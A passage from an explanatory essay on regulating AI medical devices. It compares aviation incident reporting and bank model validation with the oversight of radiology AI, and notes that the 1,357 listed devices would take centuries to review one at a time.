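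Aviation's incident-reporting system would only partly help hospitals. European law requires aviation staff to report certain safety incidents within 72 hours and largely protects them from punishment for honest mistakes. Radiologists would probably report more of their own errors if they had similar protection, but they can't report a missed cancer that nobody has noticed. Tesla's crashes left damaged cars and electronic records, whereas a missed cancer leaves a file marked "normal". Hospitals would therefore still need the registry checks.

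The number of products is another obstacle. The FAA could negotiate the evidence for one altitude adviser with one company. A medical regulator that assigned one specialist to the 1,357 AI devices on the FDA's list, at three months each, would need about 340 years to finish. Banks are a better example, because a large bank may have hundreds of models and its validators examine the riskiest most closely. Supervisors could also save time by writing one standard operating domain for each common type of product, to go with the data limits they publish.
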